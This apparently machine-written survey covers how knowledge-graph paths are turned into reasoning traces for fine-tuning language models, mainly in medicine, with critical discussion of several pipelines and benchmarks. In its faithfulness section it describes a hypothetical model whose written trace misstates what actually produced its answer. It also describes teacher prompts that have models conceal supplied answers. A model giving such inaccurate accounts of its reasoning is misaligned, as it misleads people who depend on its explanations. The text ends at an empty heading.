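# Writing Step-by-Step Reasoning from Knowledge Graphs to Train Language Models in Specialised Fields

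## What does it mean to write reasoning from a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which named relations join one entity to another. Wikidata is a general-purpose example. In medicine, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges many clinical vocabularies, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one entry. It links these entries by relations such as "treats" and "causes". Since about 2023, researchers have turned chains of such facts into written, step-by-step reasoning and trained language models on it. Most of this work concerns medicine, though *Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies the idea to travel. Researchers hope that a model trained on many such chains will work through new specialist questions one sound step at a time. It is harder to determine whether the model uses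 the steps it writes or has only learned to produce them.

### Triples, paths and hops

One fact in a graph is a triple: a first entity, a relation and a second entity. When each triple in a chain begins with the entity that ended the last, the chain is a path, and each triple on it counts as one hop. In a path of $N$ hops, the triple at hop $k$ has the form

$$(x_{k-1},\ r_k,\ x_k) \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, N$$

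where each $x$ is an entity and each $r$ a relation, so that the entity which closes one hop opens the next. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, who built a medical training curriculum from UMLS, give this two-hop path:

- (diabetes mellitus, predisposes to, kidney disease)
- (kidney disease, causes, anaemia)

Kidney disease appears in both triples. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis (2024), in *Thinking with Knowledge Graphs*, call such an entity the bridge entity. A two-hop question is harder than a one-hop question largely because of it: the question can mention diabetes, ask for something that depends on anaemia, and leave the reader to think of the kidneys. A question on this path might run:

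> A man has had diabetes for twenty years. Over the past few months he has begun to tire easily and to lose his breath on the stairs. He eats well and has had no bleeding. Which blood-test result would best explain his symptoms? (A) a high platelet count (B) a low haemoglobin level (C) a low white-cell count (D) a low cholesterol level

A reasoning trace, meaning the written steps that come before the final answer, could be as short as this:

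> Long-standing diabetes often damages the kidneys. Damaged kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. With too few red cells, the haemoglobin level falls, and the patient becomes tired and breathless. The answer is B.

The first sentence restates the first triple. The next two explain the second and add a hormone that appears in neither triple. Dedhia and colleagues mention the same hormone when they explain the path, because "causes" alone explains very little. So the path determines which entities the trace should cover and in what order, while the writer, usually another language model, supplies the mechanism and the prose.

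### Training on question, trace and answer

The standard way to use such material is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example texts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A teacher model writes the traces, and a student model trains on them. Each example combines a question, a trace and an answer in a single text. At every position, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the correct tokens so far, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the correct one more likely. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave the correct token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%.

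Developers usually count the penalty only on the trace and the answer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning, gives the loss in a form equivalent to

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and the mask $m_j$ is 0 for tokens of the question and 1 for the tokens that the student should learn to write. The question still shapes every prediction, since the student reads it first, but the student gains nothing by predicting it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Z1* (2025), which fine-tunes a coding model on reasoning traces, follows the same rule. It is a convention all the same. In a comparison on 30,000 synthetic examples, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning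 for African Languages* (2025) reports a slightly lower average score with the mask than without it, 38.7 against 39.4.

For a question $q$, trace $r$ and answer $a$, the student is learning the probability

$$p(r, a \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r)$$

Because the last factor depends on the question as well as the trace, it doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow from the trace. A student that can pick B from the patient's symptoms alone may ignore the trace without penalty. The trace is also far longer than the answer, which in a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so nearly all of the loss measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's wording.

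### Why specialised fields want written steps

Medicine has large banks of examination questions with marked answers, but few show the steps that lead to the answer. Writing these steps by hand is expensive, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues noted in *STaR* (2022), and fixed templates work only where a general method of solution is already known. Kansal and Jha (2026) similarly note in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* that expert annotation of intermediate steps is hard to obtain in quantity outside mathematics and logic. A curated graph already holds many of the links that an expert would write down. Experts have already done this work in building the graph, and a program can draw paths from it until no new ones remain.

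Fine-tuning without reasoning traces can also damage a model that already writes out its reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and an answer, but nothing in the place where these models normally put their reasoning. In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a complete, non-empty trace fell to zero while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss.

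That is a reason to keep models writing traces, but a graph is not the only way to do it. Twist and colleagues preserved much more of the reasoning in those two models by leaving the empty trace out of the loss, without adding any new traces. Traces from a teacher model did not always help. When they trained a third model, Olmo-3-7B, on traces from GPT-5-mini, only 24% of its chemistry responses had a valid trace. The argument for using a graph therefore has to be based on what the steps contain.

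### Training on a graph or looking facts up in it

Most earlier systems that combine graphs with language models consult the graph when a question arrives. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis describe systems that translate the question into a formal query and run it against the graph, and others that copy relevant facts into the model's prompt. A third kind, Think-on-Graph (2023), searches outward from the entities in the question, keeping the most promising paths at each hop. For the patient above, such a system would find the entry for diabetes, follow its relations to kidney disease and then to anaemia, and answer using both triples. A fine-tuned student has no graph to consult, so it relies on the information about kidneys and anaemia stored in its parameters.

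With lookup, a correction to the graph takes effect at once, and a reader can inspect the triples behind an answer. A student model has to be retrained to learn the correction, and it leaves no record of which facts it used. But lookup depends on matching the question's words to the right entries, and it fails where the graph has a gap. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis distinguish two things a graph can offer a model: trustworthy facts, and examples of relations from which the model can generalise. The main reason to train on a graph is the hope that the model will generalise from those examples.

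Their own experiment gives that bet some support. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,262 two-hop chains from Wikidata, such as the one from the song "It Goes Like It Goes" to its composer, David Shire, and then to Shire's spouse, Didi Conn. They wrote the same triples as English sentences, as JSON (a plain data format) and as Python code, and the Python version gave the best results. The main test set shared no bridge entities (the middle entity in a chain, such as Shire) with the training set, so the model could not succeed by memorising them. However, about 99% of the test chains used a pair of relations that had occurred in training. The result is evidence that the model can follow familiar kinds of chain with new entities, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow unfamiliar kinds.

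### How the idea developed

The method builds on earlier work that did not start from graphs. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a set of questions with answers, and a few worked examples. The model attempted every question, and they kept the traces that reached the right answer. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked again for a rationale. They removed the hint from the resulting training example, as if the model had reasoned without it. They then fine-tuned the original model on both sets of traces and repeated the cycle. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the training objective as the likelihood of the trace and answer given the question, the same quantity as above.

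On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions built from the ConceptNet knowledge graph, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with traces it had produced without hints, and 72.5% when hinted traces were added. On grade-school mathematics, adding hints raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues filtered traces only by their final answer, so a random guess on a five-option question would pass one time in five. They found traces that reached the correct answer without a real argument, including some that just asserted that the question implied the answer.

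In reverse generation, which is now routine, a teacher model is shown the answer to a question and writes a reasoning trace for it. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes giving GPT-4o-mini a question, the correct answer and supporting documents. One resulting trace goes from the film *Ronnie Rocket* to its director, David Lynch, and then from Lynch to Missoula, Montana. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a dedicated generator to write the missing trace from everything else in a conversation, including the answer. Traces written with the answer visible may depend on it, which is known as anchoring.

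Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, used graph paths in the training itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to respond to a question with a plan made of relations. For "Who is the child of Alice?" the plan could be "married to", then "father of". A search procedure follows the plan through Freebase, a general graph of about 126 million triples, and the model answers from the paths the search finds, so the system still needs the graph after training. The planner's training targets were the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the correct answer. The known answer therefore determined the reasoning, much as the hint did in STaR, although a shortest path may connect two entities without being the reason that the answer is right. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances how many of the model's answers are correct against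 how many correct answers it finds. On WebQuestionsSP, one of their two benchmarks, F1 fell from 70.8 to 49.7 without the planner, and to 35.2 when random paths replaced the planned ones.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on random walks, which are paths through a graph with each hop chosen by chance. Each entity and relation had its own token, so the models could not draw on English. After training, the models had to complete triples missing from the graph, without access to the graph itself. For example, if A is the son of B and B is the son of C, then A is C's grandchild. Across five graphs, accuracy rose sharply as the maximum walk length increased from one hop to five, and in most cases dipped slightly beyond some best length. A one-hop walk contains only one fact, so the gain came from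 training on connected facts.

Wang and colleagues then tried something similar with ordinary language models. They grouped similar steps from existing worked solutions, joined them into new walks, and trained on these for 500 training steps before 2,000 steps of normal fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 47.7% accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 44.8% after the same total amount of normal fine-tuning alone. Dedhia and colleagues later built graph paths with a question and a written explanation attached for medicine, which neither experiment had used.

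### True steps, supported steps and faithful traces

Papers in this field often call a trace "faithful" when its steps match the graph. Luo and colleagues do so in their subtitle, *TRACE* (2026) uses the word in a similar way to describe FiDeLis, an earlier system, and Dedhia and colleagues check whether a trace "faithfully follows the path". This property is graph support, which means that a triple in the graph backs each step. Graph support is different from truth, and both are different from faithfulness in the strict sense, which means that the steps a model states are the ones that produce its answer.

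One of Luo and colleagues' examples shows that whether a reasoning step is true and whether the graph supports it are separate questions. The example asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's World Series in 1946. ChatGPT replied that the St. Louis Cardinals had won, and that their home during the 1946 season was Sportsman's Park. Both steps are true. The paths retrieved from Freebase led instead to Busch Stadium, the team's later home and the benchmark's answer, and Luo and colleagues present ChatGPT's reply as a hallucination. ChatGPT arguably misread the question, which was in the present tense, but the problem with its second step was a lack of support in the retrieved paths, not a factual error. The same search also returned Roger Dean Stadium, the Cardinals' spring-training ground in Florida. A step naming that as the team's home stadium would have been false despite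 having graph support.

A trace can be true and supported by the graph but still be unfaithful. Suppose a student has learned that tired, breathless patients in examination questions usually have low haemoglobin. It picks B because of those words, then writes the trace about diabetes and the kidneys. The steps are true and the path supports both hops, but the trace is unfaithful because the student would have answered B whatever the trace contained. Suppose another student has wrongly learned that diabetes destroys bone marrow, infers that haemoglobin will fall, and so answers B. Its trace is faithful, but the first step is false. A check against the graph would pass the first student and fail the second. The fine-tuning loss would also be lower for the first, because it measures only how closely the student's words match the teacher's.

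## How does a path through a graph become a question with written reasoning?

In July 2025 Dedhia and colleagues published a pipeline that turns paths through a medical graph into examination questions with written reasoning, and they fine-tuned a language model on 24,000 of these questions. They argue that general training text teaches a specialist field from the top down. It covers common diseases much more than rare ones, and a model has to infer the elementary facts from it. Their pipeline instead starts from elementary facts and combines them into harder problems.

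### Choosing a path

Their graph combines the disease portion of UMLS with DrugBank, a database of medicines, and contains 9,958 entities and 44,561 triples. They left out three relations that only sort entities into classes, such as "is a subtype of", because questions about them would test little beyond classification. To make a path, a program chooses a starting entity, picks a length of one, two or three hops with equal probability, and then walks at random between connected entities without visiting any twice.

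To spread the walks over the whole graph, the program favours starting entities that it has used less. If $f_v$ accepted questions already have the entity $v$ on their paths, $v$ gets the weight $1/(f_v+1)$, and its chance of selection is

$$P(v) = \frac{1/(f_v+1)}{\sum_u 1/(f_u+1)}$$

where the sum runs over all entities. Suppose a tiny graph has three entities, with use counts of 0, 1 and 4. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/5, which add up to 1.7, so the program starts from them with probabilities of about 59%, 29% and 12%. If the next accepted path starts at the first entity and passes through the second, both counts rise by one, and the probabilities become 48%, 32% and 19%. The weighting affects only the start. After that the walk goes wherever the triples lead, and an entity with many neighbours will keep turning up.

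The walk can also follow a triple backwards. One path in the training data starts from Au-Kline syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, and uses these triples:

- (Au-Kline syndrome, may cause, drooping eyelids)
- (Turner syndrome, may cause, drooping eyelids)
- (Turner syndrome, may cause, increased carrying angle of the elbows)

The walk goes from Au-Kline syndrome to drooping eyelids, and from there to Turner syndrome. Such a path is a chain of associations, not causes, since nobody would infer Turner syndrome from Au-Kline syndrome.

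### Writing the question and the trace

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, writes a multiple-choice question from the path. The prompt calls for a short patient history, four options, one clearly correct answer and no direct mention of the relationship being tested. For the path above, the model wrote a case about a 16-year-old girl with long-standing drooping eyelids, mild developmental delay and slightly unusual facial features. The reader must choose the physical sign most likely to go with the underlying diagnosis. The correct answer is an increased carrying angle (forearms that point away from the body). Simple filters then discard questions that are incomplete or badly formatted, or that have a wrong option nearly identical to another option.

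A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reasoning trace from the question, the options and the full path. The prompt leaves out the correct letter, but the path normally ends at or near the answer, so Gemini seldom has to find it without help. Whether this makes the traces worse for training is a question for separate experiments. The prompt also forbids any mention of the supplied context, so the finished trace reads as though Gemini had reasoned without it. Zelikman and colleagues similarly removed the hint from their training examples.

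In the Turner case, the teacher's trace goes from the symptoms to Turner syndrome, but two of the answer options are typical of that syndrome. The trace chooses the elbow sign over a webbed neck with short stature because the elbow sign is more common, occurring in over half of patients against perhaps 25% to 50% for a webbed neck. Those percentages are not in the path, and the trace never mentions Au-Kline syndrome, where the path begins.

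A one-hop item relies even less on the graph. Its only triple is (aripiprazole, may treat, schizophrenia), and the question concerns a young man with psychosis who has stopped taking his medication. All four options are drugs used for schizophrenia, so the triple can't determine which one is correct. The trace reaches aripiprazole through a comparison of the drugs' effects on movement and weight. The reasoning is sound, but it comes entirely from the teacher model's earlier training.

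### How the graders decide

Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, then compare the question, trace and answer with the path. An item enters the dataset only if both accept it. Otherwise, the program starts again with a new walk. Dedhia and colleagues used two graders so that one model's quirks would not decide the outcome, but the graders are less independent than this suggests because Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote the questions.

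The check is also looser than the paper's description of it, in which graders verify that the path supports every claim in the trace. In the printed prompt, the grader gives a single yes or no on whether the question and answer are medically accurate and follow the source, and whether the explanation follows from the source to the correct answer. A grader could reasonably accept both the Turner and the aripiprazole items under that prompt, although the facts that decide them are not on their paths. The filter should remove traces that contradict or ignore the path, but it does not ensure that the graph supports every step.

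### Why training stops at three hops

Dedhia and colleagues found that paths longer than three hops often passed through weak or meaningless connections, which made the questions less coherent and less often correct. They kept the few sensible longer paths for ICD-Bench, the test set they built from the same graph.

Even those can be odd. Kansal and Jha give a five-hop ICD-Bench question about a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. Chemotherapy has left her unable to eat properly, and her doctor is considering treatments to restore muscle. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need effective contraception. The path goes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug, before it reaches pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. Neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide appears in the question, and Kansal and Jha's model answered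 it correctly without mentioning them. A doctor could answer from one fact about steroids and the patient's age and sex.

So the number of hops in a path can be much larger than the number of inferences its question requires. Consistent with this, Dedhia and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in the wider data between path length and how often the untrained model answered correctly.

### The fine-tuned models and ICD-Bench

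The 24,000 training items divide evenly among one-hop, two-hop and three-hop paths. Traces average about 1,040 to 1,200 tokens, depending on the branch of medicine, and each ends in a single-letter answer. Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that already wrote out its reasoning, and computed the loss only on the trace and the answer. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

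The researchers trained three versions with equal computing power. QwQ-Med-1 trained on 8,000 one-hop items for 24 passes, QwQ-Med-2 on 16,000 items of one or two hops for 12 passes, and QwQ-Med-3 on the full set for 8 passes. Each run took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors.

ICD-Bench has 3,675 questions in 15 categories taken from the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diagnoses. Each category has 100 two-hop questions, 100 three-hop, 30 four-hop and 15 five-hop. The benchmark omits one-hop questions because they would mostly test recall.

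QwQ-Med-3 scored 84.72%. The fine-tuned models beat other open models by 10 to 20 percentage points, and they also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest commercial models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the path when it wrote the training traces but not when it took the test, which helps explain how models trained on its traces could outscore it. The commercial models came closest to the fine-tuned models on cancers and on circulatory and respiratory diseases, which general text covers well, and fell further behind on congenital abnormalities and disorders of the nervous system. This pattern fits the argument that a graph helps most on topics that ordinary text covers poorly.

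The comparison was uneven, however, because the open models, including QwQ-Med-3, could write up to 16 traces per question and take a majority vote, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt each. Voting usually raises accuracy, so it may explain some of the margin over the commercial models.

Dedhia and colleagues also tried making the models reconsider. Whenever a model was about to finish its reasoning, they replaced the closing marker with a phrase such as "hmm, let's double check". QwQ-Med-1 gained about as much from this as from extra votes, but the two models trained on longer paths gained more from voting. They suggest that a diagnosis depends heavily on the first list of possible diseases, so starting again with a new list helps more than rechecking the old one.

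### Depth, breadth and recalled hops

QwQ-Med-3 was trained on longer and more varied paths than QwQ-Med-1, so either difference could explain its advantage. To separate the two, Dedhia and colleagues compared four training sets under the same computing budget: 8,000 one-hop items, 8,000 three-hop items, 8,000 items of mixed length, and 24,000 items of mixed length. Accuracy on ICD-Bench rose from each set to the next, with a substantial gain from longer paths and a smaller one from the larger set.

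The best training mixture depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, the model trained only on three-hop paths did slightly worse than the one-hop model. On medium questions, the model trained on the mixed set was close to the best, and on the hardest questions, the three-hop model did better than the mixed one.

The two sets in the first comparison had the same number of items, but a three-hop item contains three triples and a one-hop item only one. The three-hop set therefore showed the model up to 24,000 triples, while the one-hop set showed it 8,000. Dedhia and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of depth with diversity held constant, but some of the gain may have come from seeing more of the graph. A cleaner test would give one model three-hop paths and another the same triples as separate one-hop questions.

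Dedhia and colleagues next examined whether the models' traces contained the path behind each question. They wrote out every hop as a sentence, and a language model judged whether the trace stated it. They then compared recall, the share of hops found, with accuracy. On two-hop and some three-hop questions, the original QwQ-32B recalled a moderate share of the hops but often answered wrongly. On four-hop and five-hop questions, its recall and accuracy both fell sharply. The fine-tuned models scored well on both measures at most lengths, and did badly mainly where recall was low, as in some questions on drugs and hormones. They conclude that the original model knows many of the facts but cannot combine them, and that the fine-tuned models can.

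Fine-tuning had trained those models to write traces that follow graph paths, so high recall is what one would expect whether or not the hops produce the answers. The printed responses leave room for doubt. In one question, a 14-year-old boy has polyps in the colon and small dilated blood vessels on the lips, and the correct answer is an abnormal tangle of vessels in the brain. The path is:

- (juvenile colonic polyposis, may be allelic with, hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia)
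- (hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, may cause, arteriovenous malformation)
- (arteriovenous malformation, may cause, intracranial arteriovenous malformation)

The first triple means that variants of the same gene may cause the two inherited conditions. The original model's 1,923-token output raised hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia several times but rejected it because that disease does not normally cause such polyps. QwQ-Med-3 reached the correct answer in 820 tokens, on the grounds that the symptoms together strongly suggested the disease. Its output never mentioned juvenile polyposis or the genetic link, although that link would have resolved the objection in the original model's output.

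Another path runs from ethinylestradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills, through stroke to gliosis, a form of scarring in the brain. QwQ-Med-3 again gave the right answer, but its explanation relied mainly on the patient's migraines, which are not on the path. A model can therefore answer correctly while its explanation includes only part of the intended chain. This test did not check whether the answer depends on the hops that do appear, which would require changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

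### Results on other medical examinations

Dedhia and colleagues created ICD-Bench and also ran QwQ-Med-3 on four established benchmarks. MedQA has questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, and PubMedQA has questions about the findings of research abstracts. The fourth benchmark is the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

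| Benchmark | QwQ-32B, one trace | QwQ-Med-3, one trace | QwQ-32B, vote | QwQ-Med-3, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 | 87.09 | 85.39 |
| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 | 78.02 | 78.19 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 | 71.62 | 73.25 |
| MMLU, medical part | 90.46 | 90.64 | 91.56 | 92.90 |

The gain on MedMCQA is small but survives voting. On PubMedQA a gain of five points shrinks to 0.17 once both models vote, so fine-tuning may mostly have made the answers more consistent there, which voting achieves without any training. On MMLU the single-trace scores are almost level. Three of its six subjects rose and three fell, and a clearer gain appears only with voting. (The paper gives the original model's voting score as 91.56 in one table and 91.33 in another.)

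MedQA scores fell instead, by 2.9 points with one trace and 1.7 with voting. Dedhia and colleagues say the external benchmarks mainly test factual recall, which would give a model trained to combine facts little advantage. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. MedQA is also the closest of the four benchmarks to the training data, because its typical question is a patient history followed by a choice of answers, the form that Gemini 2.0 Flash had to imitate. Training on 24,000 items in a single style may have weakened some of QwQ-32B's existing abilities.

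The external results also change the ranking against commercial models. On MedQA, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 93.95%, more than eight points above QwQ-Med-3 with voting. Dedhia and colleagues attribute such gaps to the larger models' scale, computing power and private data. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had those advantages on ICD-Bench too and scored lower than QwQ-Med-3, so much of QwQ-Med-3's lead there probably depends on features specific to that benchmark.

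### What ICD-Bench can measure

The same graph, prompts and models produced both ICD-Bench and the training set. A student model trained on this pipeline's output has therefore already been exposed to its typical phrasing, wrong options and selection of facts, whereas o3 had not. If the graph contains an error, the student may learn it in training and then be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

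As a precaution, Dedhia and colleagues removed any training item whose path exactly matched a test path, and any that shared a run of 18 words with a test question. They deliberately allowed partial overlap, to test whether a model could learn single facts and then combine them in new ways. The overlap is large. The training paths contain about 48,000 triples, counting repeats, which is more than the whole graph contains.

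Kansal and Jha measured the overlap between test questions and a nearly identical training set of 24,660 items. For each test question, they found the longest run of consecutive triples that also occurred in some training question. Most test questions shared at least one triple with the training data, but only 1.0% shared a run of three. Their 14-billion-parameter model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on the same data, answered 82.0% of the questions with no shared triple and 78.4% of those with a shared run of three. The second group has only about 37 questions, so one answer changes its score by almost three points. Still, there is no sign that the model did better by remembering whole paths.

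The same numbers show that questions made of familiar triples were no easier for the model than questions made of unfamiliar ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model succeeds by combining facts from its training. Perhaps it knew most of the facts before fine-tuning and mainly learned how to approach such questions.

A Princeton senior thesis, *One Hop at a Time* (2026), extends the same graph to 45,746 entities and 702,290 triples, and fine-tunes smaller models on 116,859 generated questions. The models improved more on three-hop chains that contained a familiar triple than on entirely new ones, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Improvement is a better measure of what training added than the final accuracy Kansal and Jha report, which also depends on how easy the questions were to begin with. The thesis's 14-billion-parameter model gained 31.9 points on MedQA and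 9.71 on ICD-Bench, so the method does not always lower MedQA scores. Its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, may have had more room to improve than QwQ-32B.

The claim about hard questions also needs correcting. To sort ICD-Bench by difficulty, Dedhia and colleagues had QwQ-32B attempt each question 16 times and divided the questions into five bins by its success rate. They then reported that QwQ-32B scored close to zero in the hardest bin and that graph training accounted for nearly all the accuracy there. But that bin holds the questions QwQ-32B failed most often, so any model that makes somewhat different mistakes will look better than QwQ-32B on them, whatever its training.

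Figures from Kansal and Jha give a fairer baseline. With voting, QwQ-Med-3 scored 96.75% in the easiest bin and 49.69% in the hardest. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model without graph training, scored 19.94% in the hardest bin. The gap of about 30 points is large, but the models differ in size and only QwQ-Med-3 used voting. Comparisons among the three QwQ-Med models are sounder because none of them was used to define the bins. In those comparisons, longer training paths helped most on the hardest questions.

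A question with a wrong or debatable answer would also tend to land in the hardest bin, since a competent model would repeatedly fail it. At least one printed ICD-Bench question has an answer that its path does not supply. The patient has pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a disease in which tiny stones form in the lungs. The path continues to pulmonary hypertension and then to its treatment with nitric oxide, which is not among the options. The answer marked correct is sildenafil, which strengthens the effect of nitric oxide on blood vessels, but no triple on the path includes sildenafil. A model could recite every hop and would still need outside knowledge to choose it. It is unknown how common such questions are, but doctors could estimate this by answering a random sample without seeing the marked answers.

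Dedhia and colleagues list several limits of their method. The model can learn only about entities in the graph. All the questions are multiple-choice, and turning a graph into open-ended tasks that resemble clinical work remains difficult. Their difficulty measure needs the correct answers in advance. They tested the method only in medicine, and fields such as law and banking lack an equally reliable graph.

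Another Princeton thesis, *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* (2026), applies the method to chemistry, using a graph of 53,226 entities and 90,470 triples. It fine-tunes two Qwen2.5 models on 119,006 questions of one or two hops and tests them on 13,499 questions of three hops. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 38.8% to 52.1%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 57.0%. The pipeline evidently works on another scientific graph and on paths one hop longer than those in training. As in medicine, the test questions come from the same graph as the training questions.

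### Paths for a model that searches

A student model trained on these traces answers from memory, whereas *MedResearcher-R1* (August 2025) uses graph paths to train an agent that looks things up. Its training examples are trajectories, or reasoning traces interspersed with searches and their results.

The pipeline builds its own graphs instead of using a curated one. Qwen3-235B extracts medical terms from more than 30 million research abstracts, and the pipeline keeps only the very rare ones. For each rare term, a program queries a search engine and extracts triples from the results, which form a small graph around that term. The program then takes the longest path in the graph, whereas Dedhia and colleagues stopped at three hops because longer paths lost their meaning. Medical experts check the extracted paths to guard against this. To keep the questions difficult, the pipeline writes a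 new one whenever either o3 or GPT-4 gets a question right more than half the time.

A language model uses the path and its neighbouring entities to write a question, its answer and an outline of the reasoning. The outline cannot teach an agent to search, because it contains no searches, and the teacher model, o3, would have no reason to look for entities that the outline already names. The researchers therefore replace each entity on the path with a placeholder and a vague description. For the path from diabetes to anaemia, the outline might read: "Start from the patient's long-term disease. Find Entity A, an organ disorder that it makes more likely. Then find Entity B, a blood condition that Entity A causes." Given this outline and a set of search tools, o3 has to find the entities itself, and its searches become part of the trajectory.

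About 70% of the 2,137 trajectories come from this procedure. For the rest, o3 received only the question, so that the student would not learn to take the longest route when a shorter one exists, and the researchers kept the trajectories with correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then applied reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, they masked the tool outputs out of the loss because the agent writes the searches but not the results.

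The finished agent scored 27.5 out of 50 on MedBrowseComp, a test of medical questions that require searching. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 25.5, the same as OpenAI's o3 deep research system. With only 50 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3.5, so a two-point lead could easily be chance.

The agent's score fell to 24.2 without the masked outlines and to 23.0 with common medical terms in place of rare ones. These drops alone are also within the noise, but both changes lowered scores on two general search benchmarks as well. Removing the outlines lowered the score by 9.1 points on GAIA and 6.2 on XBench-DeepSearch. The agent also had a purpose-built tool for searching drug records, trial registries and medical literature. Without it, the agent scored 23.1 on MedBrowseComp, below both o3 deep research and Google's equivalent, so the graph-based training alone does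 not explain the agent's lead over them.

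## How are reasoning steps found for questions that already have answers?

Dedhia and colleagues started from a path and had a model write a question to fit it. Other researchers start from an existing question with a known answer, search a graph for paths that connect the two, and ask a teacher model to write out the reasoning those paths suggest. This is usually reverse generation, because the teacher model has the answer before it writes the reasoning. Questions from real examinations avoid many of the oddities of generated ones, but nobody built the graph around them, so it may not contain the reason an answer is correct.

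### From an examination question to a set of paths

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, April 2025) applied this approach to 55,071 question-answer pairs from seven medical datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The researchers searched PrimeKG, a graph that links diseases, symptoms, drugs, genes and parts of the body. They used GPT-4o for every step that required reading or writing.

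One example question describes a patient with difficulty walking, a broad-based gait and swelling of both optic discs, where the optic nerves enter the eyes. The answer is medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. GPT-4o first lists the medical entities in the question and answer. An embedding model, which represents phrases as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, then finds the PrimeKG entries most similar to each entity. If one of these entries has the same name as the entity, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the most similar entry if the similarity score is above 0.85. If no entry scores that high, GPT-4o reads the question and answer and chooses one of the entries, or none.

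"Difficulty walking" and "broad-based gait" have exact matches in the graph. "Bilateral optic disc swelling" is matched to "abnormality of the optic disc", which omits that both discs are swollen. Swelling on both sides suggests raised pressure inside the skull, a reason to suspect a tumour. The pipeline also drops about 9,300 question-answer pairs in which it finds no entity in the question or the answer. This can happen when the answer is a number, because the graph is made of named things and has no entry for most doses or probabilities.

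The program then finds the shortest paths between each entity in the question and each entity in the answer. Wu and colleagues prefer short paths because they want concise reasoning. For example, one path runs from difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma. Many paths can tie for shortest, so GPT-4o picks the three most relevant for each pair of entities. A question with five entities and a one-entity answer could therefore have fifteen paths. If a pair has fewer than three paths, Wu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to keep them all, regardless of relevance.

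### Writing the trace and recovering the answer

GPT-4o then receives the question, the answer and the paths, and writes the trace. The prompt instructs it to reason as if it had not been given the answer, to present useful paths as its own discoveries, and to mention neither the paths nor the answer provided. It may ignore the paths if they seem wrong. If its reasoning leads to a different answer, it should acknowledge a possible mistake and revise. Most traces should therefore end at the marked answer. A reader cannot tell which traces relied on the graph, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many did.

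GPT-4o then answers each question again, with the finished trace in its prompt and instructions to use that reasoning. The trace is kept if this answer matches the one marked correct. This filter cut 45,725 traces to 32,682. The whole project cost about $3,600 in API fees, or 11 cents for each trace kept.

About 94% of the MedQA traces passed the filter, but only 51% of the PubMedQA traces did, and PubMedQA accounted for 78% of all rejections. A general medical graph probably contains few of the research findings that PubMedQA covers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0% over six benchmarks when trained on the filtered traces and 53.9% when trained on all of them. More than half of that gain came from PubMedQA, while the score on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 17.8% to 16.4%.

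### Results against the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces

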